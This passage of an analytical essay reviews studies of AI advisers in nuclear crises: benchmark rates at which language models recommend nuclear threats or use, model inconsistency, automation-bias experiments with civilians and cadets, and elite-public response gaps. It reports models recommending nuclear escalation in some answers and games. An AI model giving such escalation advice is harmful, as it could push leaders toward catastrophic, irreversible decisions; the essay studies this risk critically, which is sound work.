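The benchmark appears to contradict Payne's games partly because the two studies count different things. The benchmark counts single answers, while Payne's 95% counts whole games, in which the two sides together made about 31 decisions on average. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games of that length would include it at least once. The rest of the gap could come from Payne's scoring, the different models or the way a crisis builds up over many turns. A government that consulted an aid throughout a long crisis would also give it many chances to recommend something extreme.

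The advice depended heavily on which country the model was advising. The average rate of nuclear recommendations was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. These differences are not necessarily bias, since Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and some models' explanations mentioned a country's real policies. But a model that seems restrained when an American tester questions it may give more dangerous advice to another government, possibly the other side in the same crisis.

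The added sentences had less effect. Mentioning a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the nuclear rate by 8 points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM, and did not significantly change it for the other five models.

The models were also inconsistent. On average, a model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the questions, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek the figure was 42%. Someone who already favoured a nuclear threat could sometimes get a model to recommend one by asking again. This is a realistic worry because participants in the workshop that Pogrebna and Paul describe embraced AI output that suited them.

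The benchmark's fixed options leave out much of what a good adviser might suggest, such as contacting the rival privately, consulting allies or waiting for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a small sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation, usually suggesting that the listed options be combined or have conditions attached. The benchmark may therefore make some advice look blunter than it would be in practice.

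Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against using the results to rank models by their fitness for nuclear decisions. No expert has answered the same questions, so nobody knows whether a rate of 8% or 23% is higher than a human adviser's.

### From a model's advice to a human decision

In Payne's games, the models played leaders rather than advising them. Their choices took effect immediately, and no person could reject them. A model that chooses a nuclear strike to win a game might still advise a president against one, or it might recommend a strike that the president would refuse. The models in the benchmark were asked for recommendations, but nobody had to act on them.

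These studies therefore give rough estimates of *q*, the chance that an AI recommends escalation, but no information about *e*₁ − *e*₀, the difference its advice makes. Burga's experiment, by contrast, measured people's decisions but not how often a real model would recommend a strike.

An AI could also make a crisis more dangerous without recommending anything. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could do this by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information. A model that always recommended restraint could still have these effects, and testing its recommendations would not reveal them.

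Researchers could start to connect the two halves of the argument by giving the benchmark's escalation scenarios to officials and officers. Jensen and colleagues call for such expert answers, which would show how often human advisers recommend nuclear threats or nuclear use. If those advisers urged escalation in 30% of crises and an AI that replaced them did so in 20%, the AI could make escalation less likely even if its advice was just as persuasive as theirs.

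The researchers could then collect many answers from a model set up as a defence ministry would use it, and show the answers to a second group of officials. Each official would make an initial choice, read a randomly chosen answer that urged either escalation or restraint, and choose again. A control group would choose twice without advice. Another group could read the same answers labelled as the work of human staff.

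Such an experiment would need more people than most of the studies so far. It would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in escalation from 10% to 20%. Lamparth and colleagues' study had only slightly more experts than that in total.

The researchers would also have to multiply the two chances separately for each scenario, because multiplying their averages can give the wrong result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two kinds of crisis are equally common. In the first, the AI urges escalation 40% of the time, and its advice raises the chance that a leader escalates by 30 points. In the second, it never urges escalation, and leaders would ignore it if it did. Multiplying the averages, 20% and 15 points, gives an added risk of 3 points. The true figure is 6 points, the average of 12 points in the first kind of crisis and zero in the second.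 It is higher because the AI urges escalation only in the crises where its advice would influence leaders.

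## Does it matter that the advice comes from a machine?

If people defer to machines, a warning from an AI should lead to more strikes than the same warning from a human analyst. If people distrust machines, it should lead to fewer. Researchers can tell which is right only if some people get identical advice from a human, because the total effect of an AI's advice has two parts:

**Effect of AI advice = (AI advice − same advice from a human) + (same advice from a human − no advice)**

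Each term is the share of people who strike. The first bracket is the effect of the machine, and the second is the effect of the message. In Burga's experiment the two effects added up to about 23 percentage points, but they can't be separated because no group got human advice. If 29% of people would have struck on the advice of an equally reliable analyst, the machine would account for only about two of those points. If 40% would have, the machine would have reduced the share who struck by about nine points.

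No published experiment appears to have measured whether people respond differently to a nuclear warning when it comes from a machine rather than a person. The largest military experiment to measure this effect used a much simpler task.

### Friend or enemy

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults except in Russia and China, where they covered only city residents.

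Respondents had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, judging by features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They practised five times with no time limit and immediate feedback. They then completed ten test rounds, five easier and five harder, with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. After they answered, a "team member" usually gave a recommendation, and respondents could keep their answer or switch.

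The West Point study later reused the same nine conditions. In eight, an AI algorithm or a human analyst gave advice that was either right or wrong, and the adviser was either well tested or still in testing. In the ninth, respondents received no advice, so their first answer was final. Respondents read either that the adviser "has undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" or that this testing and training was still under way. The wording was the same for AI and human advisers.

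People switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice, but they had a reason to switch only when the advice contradicted them. The nine conditions were about equally common, so the advice was wrong about half the time. Advice that is right at random half the time will contradict about half of anyone's answers, however accurate those answers are. If nearly all the switches followed a disagreement, people switched in about 46% of disagreements.

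Respondents were not necessarily wrong to defer to the advice that often. In the practice rounds, they identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing. In the easier rounds they could in principle check the advice, but many probably couldn't do so in seven or ten seconds.

### Almost no difference between AI and human advice

When the adviser was well tested, people switched their answers most often for the human, but when it was still in testing, they switched more often for the AI. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to an analyst who is still learning.

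The results are clearest for people with a perfect score in practice, who switched about 20% of the time for a well-tested AI and 16% for one still in testing. They switched around 24% of the time for a well-tested human, about as often as people who had done badly in practice. Skilled people therefore seemed to trust a well-tested human analyst slightly more than a well-tested AI.

In Horowitz and Kahn's regressions over the whole sample, the "well tested" label raised switching by about 1.7 points for AI advice and 1.6 points for human advice. People could prefer the human under one label and the AI under the other only if the label mattered more for human advice, so these nearly equal effects make such a reversal unlikely.

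In another of their regressions, AI advice appears to have a larger effect, raising switching by 4.5 percentage points. Rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch, can explain almost all of that increase. The regression includes all 90,160 rounds, so its comparison group is about four-fifths rounds with human advice and one-fifth rounds with no advice. If people switched 23% of the time with either kind of adviser, the comparison group would average about 18.4%, and AI advice would appear to add 4.6 points.

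Kahn and colleagues found the same in the young, university-educated part of this sample. These people switched in 12.1% of cases after AI advice and 11.1% after human advice, and the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's summary table gives 23% for the same people, so the lower rates probably use a narrower definition of switching. West Point cadets also made almost no distinction between AI and human advice.

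Advice influenced people in this task, but it hardly mattered whether a machine gave it. That is evidence against both general deference to AI and general distrust of it, at least for a quick factual judgement by members of the public in 2022.

### Does a little knowledge make people rely on AI more?

The average could hide opposite reactions in different people. Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people who know nothing about AI would avoid it, those who know a little would trust it too much, and those who know a lot would rely on it about as much as they should. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding.

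They scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1. Familiarity (such as having read about AI in the news) and experience (such as programming) each counted for two-fifths of the score, and a two-question quiz for one-fifth. They then estimated how often people at each level would switch after AI advice:

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
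| Knowledge of AI (quiz) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience of AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The rise on the left is fairly convincing, but the fall on the right is much less so. The estimates for combined background come from this curve, where *K* is the person's score:

**Log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289 × *K* − 1.547 × *K*²**

The curve peaks where *K* = 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, so most were on the rising part, and the fall depends on a small, unusually knowledgeable minority. The 16% at the end of the curve is its value at a score of 1, but the highest score in the summary statistics is 0.86. At that score the curve gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The 16% for quiz knowledge is no better supported, because only 25 of 9,016 people answered both questions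 correctly.

An equation of this shape also has to turn somewhere and cannot level off. The plain averages, which don't depend on the equation, did rise, fall and then flatten, but they peaked near a score of 0.22 rather than 0.42. A fairer test would be to fit separate lines to people with low and high scores and see whether the line for high scores slopes down.

The result for people who know least about AI has a different weakness. About a third of the rounds with AI advice are missing from this analysis, apparently because people did not answer questions about their politics or their attitudes to AI. The attitude questions offered "don't know" as an answer, and people who know least about AI are the most likely to choose it. The analysis may therefore have lost many of the people whose aversion it was supposed to measure.

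Even a perfect curve would show only how much people relied on AI advice. Switching to a right answer counts the same as switching to a wrong one, so a switching rate of 25% isn't evidence of over-reliance, nor is 20% evidence of aversion. People who know little about AI might also be less willing to take advice from anybody. Horowitz and Kahn could check this by using data they already have to draw the same curve for human advice. If the two curves had the same shape, the pattern would not be specific to advice from machines.

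They do report one result on the quality of people's decisions. Among those who did badly during practice, the accuracy of switches after algorithmic advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. This fits the idea that knowledge helps people judge the advice. But when Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice, background in AI did not predict whether people followed it. They tested for a steady rise or fall, so they could have missed a rise followed by a fall.

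If most people are still at the stage where more experience with AI makes them rely on it more, giving officers a short introduction to AI could increase their reliance on it, and only much deeper training would reduce it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz applies the argument about experience to nuclear-armed states, though he thinks their use of AI will depend more on how confident they are that they could retaliate after a first strike.

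### Experiments outside the military

Psychologists have often compared human and machine advisers, and people preferred the human in some studies and the machine in others. *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) combines 163 studies with 82,078 participants and argues that the preference depends on whether people think the AI is more capable than a human at the task and whether they think the task needs a personal touch. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable and the task was impersonal, and preferred humans otherwise. MIT Sloan gives sales forecasting as an example of a task where people preferred AI.

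The preference for AI averaged 0.27 standard deviations, and the preference for humans averaged 0.50. An effect of 0.27 is modest, meaning that if one person rated an AI and another rated a human, the AI would get the higher rating about 58% of the time.

Recognising a missile attack is an impersonal task, so on this theory leaders would prefer whichever source they thought was better at it. They might treat a recommendation to launch differently, because they may feel that launching calls for human judgement even if they think the AI is excellent at detecting missiles.

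But the theory predicts averages much better than it predicts any one experiment. In the supplementary analyses of *AI Aversion or Appreciation*, even under the conditions that favoured AI most, the range expected to contain 80% of new studies ran from −0.26 to 0.66, so a new study could easily find that people preferred the human. The combined studies cover subjects such as job interviews, medical advice and news writing, and none of their titles mentions nuclear weapons or an international crisis.

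Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) reviewed two decades of experiments on consumers and found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that this aversion is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Attitudes measured in 2022 may therefore be out of date.

The difficulty of the task could also matter. In all three crowd-counting experiments by Bogert and colleagues, the extra weight people gave to the algorithm's advice over the crowd's average guess was larger for harder photographs, by 0.035 to 0.038 on the weight-on-advice scale. In the second experiment, where each person got advice from both sources, people clearly favored the algorithm only for the harder photographs.

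This would be worrying for nuclear warning, which requires very hard judgements. But Bogert and colleagues cite earlier studies that found no effect of difficulty, or the opposite effect. Horowitz and Kahn's data do not show this pattern either. Harder rounds raised switching by about 3.5 points for AI advice and 4.1 points for human advice, so difficulty made people more likely to follow advice from either source.

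### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in what people had to decide, how much was at stake, whether they could check the advice and what they knew about the adviser.

| Study | Decision and stakes in the scenario | Could people check the advice? | Experience of the adviser during the study | AI compared with a human source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogert and colleagues | Estimate the size of a crowd; low | Roughly, by looking again | None with feedback | AI had more influence |
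| Horowitz and Kahn | Identify an aircraft; moderate | In the easier rounds | None with feedback, only a label | Almost no difference |
| Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg | Take military action in a crisis; high | Probably not | Probably none | AI had less influence |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Approve an airstrike; high | Better when they got more detail | Not reported | AI had less influence, but the gap shrank with more detail |
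| Burga | Launch a nuclear strike; extreme | Yes, against 25 indicators | Four practice crises with feedback | Not tested |

The machine's influence declines down the table as the decision moves from answering a factual question to authorising force. But the respondents also change, from the public to experts and soldiers, so the table alone cannot show that higher stakes cause the decline. The Israeli study is better evidence because it varied the stakes within one experiment. Its participants preferred human sources more strongly when a strike would harm more civilians.

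The human adviser also differs between studies. In Bogert and colleagues' study, participants favored the algorithm over a crowd of ordinary people. Participants in the aircraft task rated it slightly above an analyst still in testing and slightly below a well-tested one. Those in the Israeli study favored intelligence officers over the algorithm. People may view AI similarly in all these studies but think more highly of some humans than others. This would fit the finding that people prefer whichever source seems more capable, and it suggests that an AI would have trouble matching the influence of an experienced missile-warning team.

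Experience could reverse that order. An AI with a perfect record might be more persuasive than an analyst nobody has worked with, but it might also lose more influence after a mistake. In Bogert and colleagues' third experiment, participants gave bad advice about 11 points less weight than good advice when it came from a crowd, and more than 14 points less when it came from an algorithm. They were reacting to implausible numbers rather than to a known failure. Still, the result suggests that the collapse in trust after Burga's AI failed might have been slightly smaller if a human analyst had made the same error.

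A study published by the Australian Army Research Centre put people in realistic simulations and recorded whether they used lethal force. Input from an AI had no detectable effect on their choices. The researchers conclude that people may not always consider an AI's data at all, although most work in the field assumes they do. If people ignored the advice in a nuclear crisis, it would not matter whether it came from a machine.

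### The missing nuclear test

None of these studies can show whether a president would respond differently to a nuclear warning because an AI produced it. A direct test would combine the design of the aircraft experiment with the topic of Burga's.

Participants would read about a crisis involving a possible missile attack, with satellite and radar reports to examine. They would estimate the chance that the attack was real and choose whether to wait, raise the alert level or launch. Then they would read a warning, such as "There is an 85% chance that a nuclear attack is under way", and answer both questions again. Researchers would randomly attribute the warning to an AI or a human analyst and keep the rest of the wording the same.

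The experiment would also randomize whether the warning was right. The reports would support the warning in one version and point to a sensor fault in the other. A fifth group would answer twice without any warning, to measure how often people change their minds on reflection.

| | Warning is right | Warning is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **From an AI** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **From a human analyst** | Group 3 | Group 4 |
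| **No warning** | Group 5, split between the two sets of reports | |

If group 2 launched more often than group 4, getting the warning from a machine would make people more likely to start a nuclear war by mistake. If group 1 also launched more often than group 3, by a similar amount, people would be giving the AI's warnings more weight whether they were right or wrong. If the AI raised launches only when it was wrong, it would be making people worse at telling true warnings from false ones.

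The AI and the human analyst would need to be right equally often in a set of practice crises. Each participant could work through these with one of the two advisers, and half the participants could see their adviser make one serious mistake. This would show whether Burga's result is specific to machines or applies to any adviser with a perfect score. The experimenters should also ask participants how accurate they expected their adviser to be, to separate doubts about accuracy from a preference for people.

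Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose 31% of people launch after a false warning from an AI, as in Burga's study, and 21% after the same warning from a human. Researchers would need about 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and nearly 1,300 in each group if the gap were five points. They could easily recruit that many members of the public, but not that many officials. Schwartz and Horowitz showed that politicians will answer questions about nuclear threats, but they had only 117 MPs. A sample of that size, split into two groups, would reliably detect only a gap of 20 points or more. Officials could each judge several crises, as the aircraft respondents did, but they might then notice that the source kept changing and guess the purpose of the study.

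A president would probably hear an AI's warning from a general, so the most realistic version of the experiment would add a third source, a human warning team that had used an AI. If people treated that team's warning like one from human analysts alone, any distrust of AI would disappear once a person passed the message on.

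## Do results from the public hold for officials and officers?

Almost all the participants in the nine-country aircraft experiment and Burga's experiment on nuclear strikes were people who would have no part in a real launch decision. Officials and officers might be harder to sway, because they have trained for crises and would have to answer for the outcome, or they might reason much as everyone else does. Kahn and colleagues also suggest that officers may rely on machines more than civilians do, because speed is an advantage in combat and officers know their own limits at that pace.

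### Different averages and different responses

Policy elites can give different answers from the public on average, or they can respond differently to the same advice. Only a difference in response shows that an experiment on the public gets the influence of an AI wrong. It takes four groups to measure one:

**Gap in response = (elites with advice − elites without) − (public with advice − public without)**

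In Burga's experiment, about 9% of people launched a strike with no AI and 31% with a reliable one. Suppose that 2% of officers would launch with no AI and 24% with a reliable one. Officers would then be less likely to launch than Burga's participants in both cases, but the AI would have the same effect, an increase of about 22 percentage points. If the officers' figures were instead 9% and 12%, they would match the participants without an AI, but the AI would add only 3 points.

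In *Elite-Public Gaps on Salient Foreign Policy Issues*, Peez compared US executive branch staff with the public on a question unrelated to AI, measuring both their support for a policy and how much a poll changed it. In the winter of 2022–23, 253 staff and 1,004 members of the public said whether they supported more sanctions on Russia. Some, chosen at random, first read that 80% of the public was in favour. Among those not shown this poll result, 68.0% of staff and 54.8% of the public supported more sanctions. Reading it raised support by 8.3 percentage points among staff and 15.6 points among the public.

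The staff look about half as responsive as the public, but the evidence for that is weak. If Peez split each sample evenly, the 7.3-point gap in response has a 95% interval from about −5 to 20, so the staff may have responded just as much as the public. The 13-point gap in average support is much better supported, with an interval of about 4 to 22, because it has sampling error from two groups instead of four. Both gaps shrank when Peez compared the staff with citizens of similar backgrounds.

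### Cadets and civilians on the aircraft task

The best comparison involving AI advice is the West Point study by Kahn and colleagues, which compared 236 cadets with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under from the nine-country survey. The cadets did the same task in May 2025 and came from a compulsory course in international relations. All 529 students on the course were invited, and 45% completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit.

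In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice 20 times (3.9% of trials) and civilians 143 times (9.0%). Among only those trials where the advice was wrong, the regression estimates rates of 8.3% for cadets (95% interval about 4 to 12%) and 18.2% for civilians (about 15 to 21%). Adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI makes little difference, since the raw rates would be 7.8% and 18.0% if exactly half of the advice was wrong.

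Even the higher rates are probably too low. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and the regression seems to include people who had already made the same mistake as the AI. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52%. If their first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice contradicted about 199 correct answers from cadets and 414 from civilians. On that assumption, cadets followed the wrong advice in about 10% of these cases and civilians in about 35%. This estimate is rough because the test rounds had a time limit and the practice rounds did not, but it gives cadets a larger advantage than the published figures do.

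Kahn and colleagues also conclude that whatever protects cadets from wrong advice does not make them more likely to accept right advice, because the two groups rejected right advice equally often (in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials). But those figures seem to include people who had been right all along. Since about half the advice was right and few people ever switched, both rates were almost certain to be a little under 50%.

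Cadets probably started with a wrong answer less often than civilians, so they would have had fewer chances to accept a correction. The same rough method suggests that cadets accepted about half of the corrections they were offered and civilians about a fifth. But the estimate for cadets depends on only about 29 corrections, and that number would change a lot if slightly more or less than half of the advice was right. Cadets may have been less averse to the AI than civilians, or equally averse.

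The two groups also responded differently to information about the adviser's testing. Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser had been through extensive testing and 4.6% when testing was still under way, while civilians switched 11.7% and 11.4% of the time. Like the civilians, cadets were indifferent to whether the adviser was an AI or a human.

Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' attention to testing as a sign of good calibration, which is reasonable if tests predict how well an adviser performs. This attention could become a weakness in a nuclear crisis, because any warning system in service would have passed extensive tests, but mostly on simulated attacks. Officers who would dismiss an unproven aid might follow a certified one, much as Burga's participants followed the AI that had been right every time.

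### Does training explain the gap?

West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain why the cadets' results differed from the civilians'. They acknowledge that they can't prove this. The two groups also differed in several other ways, some of which could explain the result.

The civilians took the survey in 2022, and the cadets took it in 2025, after chatbots had become part of ordinary life. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task had not changed and that the average person's knowledge of AI had probably not changed much either. But they concede that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI "undoubtedly" came from tools that appeared between the two surveys.

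In their regression, among people who received wrong advice, those with more background in AI were no less likely to follow it. This makes it less likely that three more years of exposure to AI caused the gap, and equally less likely that the cadets' lessons about AI did. If training caused the gap, it may have been military training in general, such as practice at making decisions under pressure.

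The cadets' skill at the task is a more serious rival explanation. Civilians who could hardly tell the aircraft apart had some reason to defer to an adviser, while cadets could more often see that the advice was wrong. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but each score came from only five aircraft. If every civilian had the same skill, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 0.22, and the actual figure was 0.25. Most of the variation in practice scores was therefore luck, so adjusting for them removes only a small part of the effect of skill.

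Nationality could matter too. The cadets attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Comparing the cadets with only the American civilians would avoid this problem, but it would leave only about 80 of the 702 civilians if the countries contributed equally.

West Point also selects its students, so cadets may have been more careful than other people their age before they arrived. A better test of training would give the task to new cadets, final-year cadets and students at a selective civilian university in the same month. If new cadets did as well as final-year cadets, training could not be the main reason for the cadets' performance. The existing sample can't be used to make this comparison, because the youngest cadet was 21 and the average age was nearly 23.

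### What officers say and what cadets do

Cadets are years away from advising a president, but the war college officers in Lushenko's conjoint experiment were more senior. Most were between 36 and 55, and the armed forces draw their generals and admirals from this group. Each officer rated nine versions of an AI system, from strong distrust to strong trust. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral.

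| Change in the AI system | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Highest number of civilian casualties instead of lowest | −0.31 |

The officers were selective in their trust of AI but not especially distrustful, although Lushenko emphasises their scepticism. Their average trust was above the neutral point for almost every feature, including full autonomy (0.59). It fell below neutral, to 0.47, when the system caused the most civilian casualties.

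It's also doubtful that the officers were rating a decision aid. Lushenko describes the subject as strategic decision-making, but the officers read about a large war in which the US Army adopts "a new AI-enabled military technology". The scenarios differed in whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, and in how many civilians died. That sounds more like a weapon than a tool for advising a president. Lushenko argues that attitudes carry over from the battlefield to the war room, and suggests that researchers who disagree add scenarios about strategic decisions. The survey also had no public sample, so it can't show whether officers are harder to persuade than civilians.

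People can say they distrust a machine and still follow it, as some cadets did in *Robots in the moral loop* (2025). For three months, 62 cadets at the US Air Force Academy worked through simulated military operations, 41 with a robot assistant that had a humanlike face and 21 with a human assistant. The cadets then faced a choice about a conventional war with deaths in the millions. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers.

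After each cadet had chosen, the assistant recommended in writing the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. The cadets chose again. The assistant then recommended minimising civilian deaths, even if more soldiers died, and the cadets made a final choice.

| | Robot assistant | Human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after the first advice | 20 of 41 (48.8%) | 10 of 21 (47.6%) |
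| Of those, changed again after the opposite advice | 18 of 20 | 10 of 10 |

Some cadets objected to the robot in principle, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer". But overall, cadets advised by the robot changed their answers about as often as those advised by the human. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the difference between robot and human extends about 26 points in either direction, so the robot could have been much more or much less persuasive than the human. No group answered three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds simply because the researchers asked again.

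Even so, these cadets seem open to suggestion. Nearly half of them changed how they would trade civilian lives against soldiers' lives, even though the advice contained no new facts. The effect was also easy to undo, since 16 of the 30 cadets who changed their answer at first ended up back at their original one. A president who heard an AI's recommendation and then a general's objection might likewise return to a first instinct, but Blair's timeline may leave time for only one recommendation.

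### Do elites usually respond like the public?

In 2022 Joshua Kertzer combined 26 political science studies that had run experiments on both elites and the public, and made 162 comparisons between the two groups' responses. After a correction for the number of tests, the groups differed significantly in only 19 of them (12%). If the same is true of AI advice, results from the public should be a fair guide to how officials would respond.

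Elites and the public can respond very differently to a treatment even when a study finds no significant difference between them. With 100 elites and 1,000 members of the public in each experimental group, and assuming opinion is fairly evenly divided, a study can reliably detect a difference between the treatment's effects on elites and on the public only if it is about 21 points or more. That is nearly as large as the effect of the reliable AI in Burga's experiment.

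Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that most of the experiments had no significant effect on anybody. If a scenario changes nobody's mind, elites and the public will appear to respond alike, but we learn little about how they would respond to a persuasive one. When they removed 23 comparisons they considered unsuitable, such as placebo tests, and pooled similar ones from the same study, the share of comparisons with a significant gap rose to 23%.

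Of the 30 remaining treatments that clearly affected elites, 19 (63%) had a significantly different effect on the public. This figure probably exaggerates how much the two groups differ, because elite samples are often small. In a small sample, an effect tends to reach significance when chance has inflated it, and that inflation also widens the gap with the public.

The most relevant comparisons for Burga's result are the 28 in which the treatment clearly affected the public. Elites responded significantly differently in 12 of those, or 43%. So when a treatment affects the public, there is a substantial chance that elites will respond differently, though 28 treatments are too few to estimate that chance precisely. These comparisons also don't show which group would respond more to an AI warning.

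Kertzer also compared opinions on foreign policy, using surveys of 5,741 foreign policy leaders and 20,479 members of the public. After he adjusted for demographic differences, the correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.76 to 0.90, depending on the year. Elites and the public therefore tend to favour the same policies, but they may not favour them equally strongly. The correlation would be perfect even if support for every policy were exactly 20 points lower among elites than among the public.

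More recent work supports the view that elites respond as the public does, at least on some subjects. Peace Research Center Prague's *Experimental research finds no elite-public gap in how human rights are weighed* describes four experiments on citizens and parliamentarians in Britain and Germany. Human rights violations and national benefits both influenced support for arms exports, and there was no evidence that politicians weighed them differently from citizens. But arms exports are a familiar political question, while an AI system's estimate of the probability of an attack would be new to almost everyone.

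### Officials and nuclear weapons

Elites and the public differ in their attitudes to using nuclear weapons. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024), in *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, surveyed representative samples of British citizens and parliamentarians and found substantial gaps. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, attributes such gaps partly to the public's low knowledge of nuclear weapons and partly to how rarely most people think about them. Logan calls public support for nuclear use "alarmingly high and malleable", which raises the question of whether elites can be relied on to resist it.

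On this account, someone who has thought about nuclear war for years should be harder to sway than Burga's participants. That is plausible for deciding to launch, but less so for deciding whether to believe a warning. An official can know nuclear strategy well without knowing how often a new algorithm raises false alarms. Expertise might therefore lead officials to require a higher risk before striking, without making them better at judging the AI's estimate of that risk.

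The best evidence on how officials respond to information in a nuclear crisis comes from *Atomic Responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of British Members of Parliament and of government employees in policy roles in Britain and the United States. Respondents imagined they were their country's national security adviser. In one scenario, Iran had killed thousands of their country's troops with chemical weapons, and respondents had to recommend nuclear or conventional retaliation. The researchers randomly varied whether a poll showed 81% of the public supporting or opposing a nuclear response.

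| Sample | Likely to advise a nuclear strike, public opposed | Likely to advise a nuclear strike, public in favour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| British MPs (103) | 19% | 35% | 16 points |
| British government employees (406) | 26% | 42% | 16 points |
| American government employees (420) | 34% | 57% | 23 points |

MPs were the least willing to recommend a nuclear strike, but the poll influenced them as much as it influenced British government employees. The effect on MPs just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), probably because there were so few of them. Their low average support did not necessarily mean that they were hard to influence.

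Polls had less effect in a scenario where North Korea had already used nuclear weapons. The share of respondents likely to advise nuclear retaliation rose by 9 to 11 points when the public was in favour, but the effect was significant only among British government employees. A president facing a missile warning would also be considering retaliation, so outside influences might matter less than they did in the Iran scenario. But respondents knew that North Korea had attacked, whereas an AI warning would be meant to convince a president that an attack was under way.

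A short piece of information changed officials' advice about nuclear weapons in the experiment, despite their official role. This doesn't show that officials are gullible, since people who serve an elected government have reasons to consider what voters want. The study had no public sample, so it can't show whether officials are more or less responsive than other people. The government employees also came from an online survey platform, and their policy roles did not have to involve nuclear weapons.

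Elites and the public may also make the same choice for different reasons. In Schwartz and Horowitz's study, both MPs and the public backed down from an automated threat, but only the public found it more credible than a non-automated one. If officials were as likely as Burga's participants to launch after an AI warning, the participants might have believed the AI's estimate, while the officials doubted it but launched in case it was right.

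### The people nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to have given an AI warning of a nuclear attack to people whose job is to handle such warnings. The closest evidence for officials and for officers comes from studies of different people, a different task or both.

| Group | Part in a launch decision | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Presidents and prime ministers | Decide whether to launch | MPs responding to polls and to an automated Russian threat |
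| Senior commanders and close advisers | Describe the threat and recommend a response | Security experts judging AI intelligence in a crisis; war college officers rating their trust in AI |
| Missile-warning crews | Rate their confidence that an attack is under way | Cadets identifying aircraft |
| Officials and officers in Russia and China | Do equivalent jobs on the other side | City residents identifying aircraft |

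The table's last row shows a large gap in the evidence. Nearly all the elite samples are American, British or Israeli, but a false alarm in Moscow or Beijing would be just as dangerous as one in Washington. Results from American cadets may not hold for officers who trained under another system, with different penalties for questioning a superior or a machine.

The answer may also change over time. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz writes that AI is too new to nuclear systems for researchers to assess its effects from evidence. He expects people to overrate a technology during its early "hype" and sometimes to underrate it later, once it has improved. An experiment on officers might therefore find automation bias during the hype but algorithm aversion if repeated some years later.

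Presidents are unlikely ever to take part in such an experiment, but warning crews could. Crews may also be the most important group to test, because they would probably see the AI's output first and could pass its mistakes up the chain of command. Researchers would need to test them as crews, working under their real procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation can instruct its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A crew might then have to report a warning that every member doubted.

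## Does an AI aid save decision time or use it up?

A president would have minutes to act on a missile warning, and one of the main promises of AI is to save some of that time. General Cotton expected it to accelerate human decisions. Slovic and Lin fear that it will instead speed up the crisis and overwhelm leaders with information. The main experiments with AI advice can't settle this because they did not vary the time limit independently of other factors. The most detailed simulation of a president short of time had human advisers and no AI.

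### Faster analysis, less time to think

"Decision time" can mean the time available before a deadline or the time a person takes. Neither measures how the person uses that time, for example whether they check evidence, question advisers or simply accept the AI's answer.

On Blair's timeline, the time available to a president is:

**Time to deliberate = deadline − moment the president joins − length of the briefing**

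A president who must decide by minute 17, joins at minute nine and hears a one-minute briefing has seven minutes to think. If an AI helps the warning teams finish two minutes sooner, the president has nine. But if the AI also produces a risk estimate, a list of options and an explanation, and these add three minutes to the briefing, the president has only six minutes, one less than without the AI.

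The two minutes saved would also come before ground radars could confirm an attack, and no software can make them confirm it sooner. A president who joins at minute seven has more time to ask questions, but could also use that time to order a strike on satellite evidence alone.

People may not use the time an AI saves them. A president with nine minutes might decide in one because the AI sounds certain. That quick decision would be good if the AI had correctly recognised a sensor fault, but terrible if it had mistaken the fault for an attack.

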